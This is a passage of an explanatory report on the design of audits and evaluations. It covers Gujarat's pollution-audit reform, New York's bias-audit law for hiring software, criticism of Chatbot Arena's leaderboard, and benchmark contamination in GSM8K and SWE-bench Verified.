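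The evidence for back-checks comes from the factories under the old system, where auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check became more accurate, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative. It suggests that checking auditors can improve their work even when clients still choose and pay them, though probably by less than the full package of reforms did.

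### Extra inspections achieved little

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested a simpler remedy, sending government inspectors more often, in a trial that ran alongside the audit experiment. They doubled the rate of inspection for a randomly chosen group of factories, and compliance rose only slightly. According to an earlier draft by Duflo and colleagues, these factories were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the standards, so inspectors did make the visits and did find violations.

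The researchers suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong factories. When the Board chose which factories to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year but might inspect those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times a year. Using a model of the Board's decisions, Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the Board had poor information about which factories polluted most, which accurate audits could improve. The researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

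Random checks can still work well on auditors. A random visit to a factory often achieves nothing, because many factories that break the limit exceed it by too little to face a severe penalty. A random back-check has a wider effect, because auditors don't know which of their readings someone will repeat, so they have to be careful with all of them.

### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. They needed the High Court's permission to change the scheme, so random assignment and fixed fees began only in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the software that now assigns auditors, so that neither auditors nor officials have any say in who audits a particular factory. Factories still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

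Back-checks had not begun by 2019. Officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements, so they had no basis for paying auditors for accuracy. A former official told 3ie that the Board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have delayed back-checks. The Board did lack staff. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the Board's 728 posts, although the number of permits the Board had granted had more than tripled in about a decade.

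Gujarat was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's summary of an official order, *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020). It is much less clear whether the audits stayed accurate, because nobody seems to have repeated the original back-checks. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Some of their readings did not match those from the Board's inspections and from monitoring equipment at the factories. Only six reports assessed total emissions to the air, and five of those got the figure wrong. The national auditor concluded that the scheme's purpose had been "defeated".

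That verdict does not show that the reform's effect wore off. The 26 reports mostly came from power stations, refineries and other industries that differ from the textile factories in the experiment. Readings taken on different days can also differ, and the state government replied that its limits apply to concentrations, not total emissions. Still, the 80 per cent fall in false reporting came from a package that included back-checks, and the version without them may not work as well. Gujarat kept the parts that software and a price list could handle but did not start the back-checks, which needed skilled people to visit factories. Kenya similarly left the training of school committees out of its national programme.

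Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but did not adopt them. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors and leave fees to later guidelines. An agency must monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not include repeating their measurements. The rules also refer to audits that a project's own developer assigns, and it is unclear how those fit with random assignment.

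### AI companies that pay their own auditors

Illinois will require AI developers to hire their own auditors, much as factories did under Gujarat's old system. One practical advantage is that the industry pays instead of the taxpayer. A developer can also sign a contract a few weeks before it releases a model, whereas a government agency might need months to appoint someone. Developers may give more access to a firm they know and trust to keep secrets. An auditor who returns every year spends less time learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues accept that in complex fields such as financial auditing, assignments may need to last longer than a year.

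An auditor's reputation could also limit the conflict of interest. A well-known firm that certified a dangerous model might lose its other clients, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that Gujarat's more accurate auditors could charge more. But false reporting was still common. A team could audit up to 15 factories a year, so it did not have to depend on any single client, but it still had a reason to be lenient because other factories were looking for lenient auditors too.

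Credit ratings provide further evidence that payment affects judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This is only a correlation, but it comes from an industry where, as in frontier AI, a few large, well-known firms dominate and have reputations to protect.

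AI developers already have a lot of control over outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to private information through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A developer could therefore get a favourable report without anyone falsifying a number, for example by leaving its riskiest internal system out of the contract.

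A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor, which largely reconciles the arguments about funding and independence. Gujarat has run its pollution audits this way since 2015. A regulator could charge each frontier developer a fixed fee, pay the money into a pool and assign an auditor for three years. If eight firms were qualified and three had recently worked for the developer, the regulator could pick one of the other five at random. This would be slower than a private contract at first. The law would also have to guarantee the auditor the access that a developer might otherwise have offered only to a firm it liked.

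Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between audit firms and AI companies. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits, though these proposals would restrict auditors as well as help them.

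Disclosure looks like the weakest of these measures. Everyone in Gujarat knew that factories paid their auditors, and the Board responded mostly by ignoring the reports. Limiting how long an auditor may keep a client also seems insufficient, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit. Standard terms would help more if they fixed the scope and price in advance and stopped a developer from dismissing an auditor mid-audit. But a developer would keep some influence if it could still choose a different firm the following year.

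### Auditing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress provided for in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The board decides who may audit companies listed on American stock markets, investigates those auditors and can fine them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had also wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt that idea and let companies go on choosing and paying their auditors.

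The existence of the oversight board does not prove that inspecting auditors improves their work. Comparing audits from before and after 2002 would not prove it either, because the law that created the board also restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients. A better test would compare auditors who faced inspections with similar auditors who did not over the same period. The surprise back-checks in Gujarat come closer to this and suggest some improvement, but the evidence is tentative and comes from pollution readings, which are easier to verify than a company's accounts.

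Gujarat's old system also shows that the power to punish auditors is not enough. The Board could already strike off auditors who filed false reports, but it had no regular way of identifying them. An oversight body for AI would need the staff and access to repeat parts of the audits. Judging auditors would also be harder than in Gujarat, because honest evaluators may disagree about how risky an AI model is, while a chimney's emissions have a true value that two people can measure. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with the back-checker, they might guess what the back-checker would conclude. Paying for accuracy would therefore suit repeatable tests better than overall judgements of risk.

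The right number of back-checks depends on how many audits each firm does. If every audit has a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, a firm that falsifies ten audits has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked. A firm that audits a single AI developer and falsifies the report has a 20 per cent chance of being rechecked. When a law covers just a handful of developers, the regulator should therefore back-check part of every audit.

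## Mandatory bias audits of hiring software in New York

Employers in New York City largely judge for themselves whether the law on bias audits of hiring software covers them, whereas Gujarat required audits of factories that were likely to pollute heavily. Few employers in the city have published an audit, and many of the audits found by researchers reveal little about whether the software is fair. Most of the causes of this problem were in the rules before enforcement began, so they would have weakened the audits even if only ten employers had taken part.

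### The voluntary audit of pymetrics

Three years before the law took effect, computer scientists from Northeastern University examined the software of pymetrics, a start-up that recommends job candidates to employers. Applicants play twelve short games based on psychological studies. Usually 50 to 100 of the employer's best current staff play them too, and a model is trained to pick out applicants who play in a similar way. Before releasing a model, pymetrics runs it on more than 10,000 earlier players whose sex and race it knows, and checks that every group passes at a similar rate. If the model fails this check, pymetrics adjusts or abandons it.

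Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that they spent a day with pymetrics staff and read the company's internal manuals and source code. They also received eight of the working files in which its data scientists build models: an empty template, six files from recent clients, and one more client's file together with its data. Pymetrics itself selected five of the six recent clients' files at random. At the end, the researchers watched an employee train and release a model to confirm that the files matched what the company used.

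Wilson and colleagues tested whether the code carried out the bias check that pymetrics described to its clients, and whether models used race or sex as inputs. The code did what the company claimed, and the models did not use race or sex. They also looked for ways a dishonest client, a careless employee or a bad assumption about the data could let a biased model through. They fed in manipulated data about a client's staff but could not get a biased model past the check.

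The one gap Wilson and colleagues found was that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing a model without checking it for bias. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Wilson and colleagues thought this gave reasonable protection, but as with Ontario's surgical checklists, a completed form doesn't prove that anyone did the checks.

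The two sides agreed in advance on a narrow scope for the audit. Wilson and colleagues did not question the company's choice of bias measure or ask whether the games predict how well people do a job. They left out combinations of race and sex, such as black women, and did not examine the company's yearly checks on real applicants. The company paid for the work through a grant, which the university received before the company saw the findings. Four of the company's employees are co-authors of the paper, but Wilson and colleagues state that those four did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

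### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two rounds of public comment and two delays, according to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer who uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit every year, post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

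The auditor does not have to read any source code. For software that selects people, the audit consists mainly of selection rates for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. From these the auditor works out the impact ratios. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is

0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Under the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. But Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that the rule is not a legal test of discrimination, and that it flags some practices that need no scrutiny while missing others that do. The rule would flag a tool that selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, a ratio of 0.6, even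 though the gap could easily be luck. It would not flag a tool that selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, a ratio of 0.82, although chance could hardly produce so large a gap.

Local Law 144 doesn't use this threshold or any other. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

The law relies on publicity instead. Applicants can avoid employers with bad results, which should give employers and software companies a reason to improve. This seems optimistic, because people who need work can't always be selective, and the law does not require employers to offer another way to apply.

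Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results, because a bad result could help someone sue them. The penalty for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. They found audits from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 per cent), according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). In an earlier search for *NYC AI Audit Law*, an article in the Cybersecurity Law Report, Fleischer-Black found published results from only five companies, despite tips from lawyers and auditors.

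These numbers can't show that 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law, because the law doesn't cover all hiring software. Under the city's rules, software is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, the law applies if an employer gives 40 per cent of the weight to a program's score, 35 per cent to an interview and 25 per cent to a written test. If the employer swaps the first two weights, the law no longer covers the program, and nobody outside the company can see the difference.

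Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance," meaning that an outsider cannot tell from a missing audit whether the employer has broken the law. Researchers can therefore count only the employers who comply. When no audit is found, the employer might use no such software, have decided that its software isn't covered, never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit on a page that the students did not find, or have seen the results and decided to keep them private.

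Wright and colleagues analysed 13 separate audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96 per cent of which were above 0.8. They suggest that this same discretion among employers may explain the high share. An employer with a poor result could withhold it, give the score less weight so that the law no longer applies, or stop using the software. Only the last would be a success for the law, and outsiders cannot tell the three apart. The published audits may therefore be as unrepresentative as those from a group of volunteers, even though the law is mandatory.

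A longer search found more audits but not many more employers. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, some of them software companies rather than employers. The reports covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report cited in the paper. Some of that software may not score or select anyone, and some of the companies may not hire in New York, so the gap does not show how many companies broke the law.

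Audits are supposed to be annual, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the software. Others posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results were lost to anyone who hadn't saved them.

### What the published audits leave out

Missing information about applicants is the most widespread problem. Many people don't state their race or sex, and the law lets auditors leave them out of the calculation as long as the report gives the number left out. Auditors left out at least some applicants for this reason in 83 per cent of the audits, and in several they left out far more than they included.

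Even a modest number can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 20 applicants have not stated their sex. The published ratio is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. To see how far such a ratio could move, Gerchick and colleagues imagine that all the missing people belong to one group. If the tool selected s of the group's a known applicants, and x applicants are missing, the group's true selection rate lies between

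s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

The women's selection rate could be as low as 45/120, or 0.375, if all 20 missing applicants were women and the tool rejected them all. It could be as high as 65/120, or 0.54, if they were all women and the tool selected them all. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.08, so the tool might fall below the four-fifths threshold or slightly favour women.

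When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the audits that disclosed enough information, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. If those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent. A published ratio of 0.9 can therefore prove little, though neither percentage estimates how many tools are biased. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the missing applicants the tool selected, which the law doesn't require.

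An employer's audit may also contain little or none of that employer's own data, because the law allows auditors to pool records from several employers who use the same software. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants, and each selects 50 of the men. Nine of them select 48 women and the tenth selects 25. The pooled ratio is 0.91, and the tenth employer can post it even though its own ratio is 0.5. This could happen even if the software isn't at fault, because employers choose different cut-off scores.

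Readers usually could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. This may have been legal under the rules on pooling data.

Auditors may use "test data" if there is too little real data, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. The law defines test data only as data that does not come from real use of the tool. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so the scores would differ between groups only by chance, however the software treats real people. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

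The required measures are a further weakness. For software that gives scores, auditors compare the share of each group scoring above the median, a measure that Filippi and colleagues criticised. Employers rarely set their cut-off exactly at the median. The company pymetrics tested its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles, its usual cut-offs for recommending and highly recommending a candidate, so the voluntary check was closer in this respect to how employers used the software.

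On the other hand, the law requires results for combinations of race and sex, which the pymetrics audit left out and where many problems might appear. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. Some of the low ratios may be noise. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each independently has a 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one will. Ratios for small groups are the noisiest, but auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. For this reason, auditors often left Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants out of the results.

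Auditors did not always follow the existing rules. The law defines an impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it can't exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because of how one audit firm combined its data. The law also requires the date when the employer first used the tool, but 86 per cent of audits omitted it.

Some companies still advertised their audit results. One software company wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of "any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

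### One problem or seventeen

The department that enforces the law mostly waits for complaints. It received only two about hiring software in the period covered by the New York State Comptroller's audit of the department, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Applicants may not know that software rejected them, and those who do can't see whether the law covers the software.

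The complaints system also worked badly. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 line, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the December 2025 audit. One caller was told to complain to the employer in question, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

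The department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated most of these, but if all 17 were real and included the one the department found, its review caught about 6 per cent of them. The 32 companies came from lists that university researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already published, so the department was checking employers that had at least posted something.

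DLA Piper reports that when city officials decided whether a company had broken the law, they did not use their formal workbook for these reviews or seek the help available from the city's technology office. In June 2025, the department's then commissioner told the City Council that the department was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new money for the task (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga described the department's approach as "education-first".

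The department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but null compliance made such evidence very hard to obtain. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations and part of another, and promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and track whether employers renew their audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to look for violations that nobody had complained about, and would not commit to investigating all 17 cases the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt, who report this reply, work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and carried out many of those with ratios above 1.

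The city has since become more active, though not clearly on this law. Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. The department now has more money and staff and a new research division, and its priorities include algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In the autumn Levine set out a strategy for regulating AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have been made public.

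The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. A bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the department to receive complaints and recommend enforcement. This would help applicants who know what happened to them, but the office could not use complaints to find employers whose applicants never learn about the software.

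### Named platforms and government departments

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, avoids null compliance because the European Commission designates which services must undergo yearly independent audits. These are platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company can challenge its designation in court, as Amazon and Zalando did, but it can't decide for itself that the law doesn't apply. If a designated platform publishes no audit, anyone can see that the audit is missing. Auditors must also judge whether the company met each duty, whereas New York's law requires only numbers.

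Designating platforms does not make their audits accurate, and the platforms still choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories once did. The approach is also harder to copy for employers, because thousands of them in New York may use some kind of hiring software, too many to list as easily as a few dozen giant platforms.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a rare case of a transparency tool that went from pilot to requirement with its basic form intact. It is a template in which public bodies describe an algorithm they use, its purpose and how people oversee it. Several public bodies tried it in 2022, and in February 2024 the government announced that it would become compulsory for central departments. Only 33 records had been published by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

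The pilot had shown that willing organisations could complete the form, but not whether busy departments would do so when there was no fine for ignoring it. Departments describe themselves in these records, so the records are weaker evidence than an audit. But they all appear on one government website, so the committee could count them in minutes, whereas Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for New York's audits.

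### Design flaws and the effects of compulsion

No one seems to have piloted New York's audit before it became mandatory, so we can't tell whether its accuracy declined. The pymetrics audit can't serve as a baseline because it was a different kind of evaluation. Wilson and colleagues read code and tried to defeat the company's safeguards, while an auditor under Local Law 144 may only have to calculate ratios from a spreadsheet. We could learn more about the effect of scale from the comparison if New York had required audits like theirs.

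A pilot with ten willing employers would have shown that many applicants don't state their race, that pooled data can hide one employer's results and that the median is a poor cut-off. These problems come from the rules or the data, and adding more employers does not make them worse.

Critics had pointed to several weaknesses before enforcement began. Many speakers and commenters on the revised rules focused on the narrowed definition of a covered tool and the scope of the audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023). Schwarz, testifying for the New York Civil Liberties Union, told the city that the law "falls far short" of comprehensive protection (*Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools*). The research institute Data & Society understood the law as requiring employers to account for how their software treats the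 "actual population of job seekers" (*Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*), which they can't do with random numbers or other employers' records.

A pilot would have been much less likely to reveal how employers behave when publication is compulsory. Volunteers have agreed to take part, so they have no reason to argue that their software isn't covered. The low number of published audits is therefore at least partly an effect of the mandate. But the drafters made avoidance easy by letting employers decide for themselves whether their software was covered, and a stricter definition would have given them less discretion.

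Auditors' access to data also depends on both the company's willingness and the law's design. The pymetrics auditors got the source code because the company wanted the audit. In interviews cited by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors working under Local Law 144 described serious difficulty getting the data they needed. Reluctant companies may be part of the reason. However, the law also places its duties on employers, while the software companies usually hold the data and the code, so even a willing employer may be unable to provide them.

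Weak skills and procedures were a more immediate cause of the city's poor enforcement than the volume of work. The department had 32 companies' audits to review, and it missed most of what the Comptroller's staff flagged. But it had received no new money to enforce a law that covers employers across New York, and it might also have been overwhelmed if thousands of them had filed audits. The low number of audits therefore probably concealed a shortage of staff.

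New York has shown no sign yet of a shortage of auditors like California's shortage of qualified teachers. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 audit firms, three of which produced more than half of the reports. A shortage could develop if the city enforced the law strictly, although the calculations are simple enough to teach to new auditors.

Several of the repairs would be cheap. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and that the city publish all audits in one place. The city could go further and require every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered software. The statement would have to explain how much weight the employer gives to any automated score. An employer that filed nothing would clearly be in breach, and inspectors could check a random sample of the statements.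 The rules for the audits themselves would still need to change, above all to require that each audit use the employer's own applicants and the cut-off score it actually applies.

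## Chatbot Arena: a research ranking under commercial pressure

AI developers could withhold poor test scores on the website Chatbot Arena, much as employers in New York could withhold poor bias audits. The site ranks AI models by asking the public which of two answers they prefer. It began as a university project, and developers later started advertising their rankings. No law requires anyone to take part, so the case shows how high commercial stakes affect an evaluation rather than how a legal requirement does.

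### From votes to scores

A visitor types a question and gets two answers, labelled A and B, from models chosen by the site. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only afterwards. Hiding the names prevents people from judging a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that meet strong opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which also ranks players in sports and video games. Each AI model i has a strength πᵢ, and its chance of beating model j is

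P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, A beats B in 60 per cent of votes, B beats C in 67 per cent and A beats C in 75 per cent. The site can therefore estimate how A would do against C even if the two are never compared directly. It converts the strengths into scores. Ignoring ties, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of votes, and a lead of 20 points about 53 per cent.

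In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the site's method when it had collected 240,000 votes. They found that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, and developers were already citing the ranking widely. A year later, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that billions of dollars of investment were being judged by these scores.

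The project became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. It began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025, and annualized revenue from these sales had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin 2026). Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026)). Some of the companies Arena ranks are now also its customers, just as Gujarat's factories were customers of their auditors. The most detailed criticism of the ranking predates the paid service, so it can't show whether the payments affect the ranking.

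### Private tests and published winners

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made that criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which analysed about two million comparisons covering 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that the site seldom showed one of Cohere's models to visitors.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model at the same time and published only the best score. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from university laboratories. The paper identified each version's developer by asking the model who had made it, so it may have attributed a few to the wrong company.

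Meta then released its Llama 4 models. An "experimental" version reached second place, but the downloadable version gave shorter, plainer answers without emojis, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement reproduced by Willison, they said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preferences.

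Testing many versions raises the published score even if all of them are equally good. Every score contains some luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. If 27 equally good versions each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the 27 will on average be about 2.0 standard errors above the true level:

2.0 × 10 = 20 points too high

The excess is about 15 points with ten versions and about 6 with two. This is the winner's curse again, but here one company submits all the versions.

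Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by secretly submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that can publish the better of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The margins were about ±21 points, a standard error of roughly 11, so the 10 points assumed above is realistic for a short test.

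The operators' case against the study's simulation was stronger. Singh and colleagues report that testing ten versions gains about 100 points and that testing twenty gains about 50, which cannot both be right. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, adds that the result depends on how widely the simulated versions are assumed to differ. The note also separates luck from real differences in quality, and argues that helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's purpose. In the operators' own simulation, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each produced an excess of only about 11 points.

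Eleven points implies a standard error of about 5, half the one in the example. With that standard error, 27 equally good versions would produce an excess of about 10 points. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many votes, so much of the disagreement depends on how many votes each version has when the developer chooses one.

New votes also reduce the effect of luck. If a version's score is 20 points too high after 750 votes and the version then collects another 6,750, the expected error falls to 2 points. However, developers announce their rank at launch, when the error is largest. And picking the best version helps users only if they get that version, which did not happen with Llama 4.

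### Questions as training data

Developers also learn from the site what its visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2 per cent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7 per cent. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of comparisons, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3 per cent.

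LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. It also said that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent of the total, whereas it understood the study to claim 8.8 per cent. The figures are closer than they seem, because the study's 8.8 per cent covers only fully open-source models, and adding its open-weight share gives 38.6 per cent. The two sides disagree more about whether the distribution is fair than about what it was.

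To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training mix. They compared each copy with a model from Meta on 500 difficult questions taken from Arena, and another AI model judged the answers. The copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent. The data made the model better at Arena's questions without making it more knowledgeable.

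LMArena objected that no humans voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues had chosen the 500 questions because results on them correlate closely with the public ranking, but that correlation might weaken for a model trained on similar questions. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena's data helps a model with Arena-style questions, but weaker evidence of how many places a developer could gain in the ranking.

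About 7 per cent of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January. Chatbot Arena is harder to prepare for than a fixed test because the public writes new questions every day, but a developer with last month's questions still has an advantage.

This evidence does not establish how much less accurate the ranking became. Chiang and colleagues compared votes with expert judgements when less depended on the ranking. Neither the critics nor the operators repeated that check in 2025, so there is no later figure to compare with the first.

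### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to let each developer test perhaps three versions at a time. The operators accepted neither proposal. They said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, that this policy had been public since March 2024, and that they publish results only for models people can use.

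Arena did change how its site presents scores. Since September 2025, the site has marked the score of any model that its developer tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It also shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, given the margins of error (Arena). Readers can now see some of the uncertainty, but developers can still choose which version to release after seeing the private scores.

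Arena has also changed how it counts votes. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to very frequent comparisons and limiting how many times a common question counts. It later removed votes from people whose choices looked arbitrary. In 2026 it started turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had produced the earlier part of the chat. It now corrects for both biases. Arena had enough votes to find these biases, which a small pilot might have missed.

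The ranking remains influential, and the top scores are very close. In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points (±5), and all of the top ten had at least 1492, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. An extra 20 points would be enough to move a model from tenth place to first. The ranking includes models whose scores are still marked preliminary, such as a Google model in eighth place. Arena has also added rankings based on what AI agents do in real tasks, such as whether they take unauthorised actions. These rankings rely less on whether people like an answer.

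### Test questions in the training data

Most benchmarks, unlike Arena, use the same questions every time, so any that leak into training data can keep inflating scores. The cleanest way to measure this inflation is to write new questions of the same difficulty and compare the scores. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that had been public since 2021. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to show larger drops. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Leaked questions had therefore inflated some scores, but they did not explain the leading models' skill at arithmetic.

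It is fairly easy to write new school arithmetic problems that are as hard as existing ones, but it is more difficult to create equivalents of real software bugs. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that users reported in public software projects, and automated tests decide whether a model has fixed each one. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped using the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

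One reason was that models had seen the problems and solutions in training, and the other was that many of the tests were wrong. OpenAI checked 27.6 per cent of the tasks, concentrating on those that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of those it checked, or about 82 of the full 500, had tests that rejected working solutions. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, which left about 95 tasks unsolved, so faulty tests could account for most of the failures.

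The two defects make each other worse. A model that has seen the official solution can copy the details that a faulty test requires, while a model that works out its own solution fails. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may then reflect memorization more than programming skill. OpenAI has a commercial interest in its verdict because it sells models that this benchmark ranks, but the *SWE-bench Verified* page from the research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "flawed".

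### The same benchmark under different conditions

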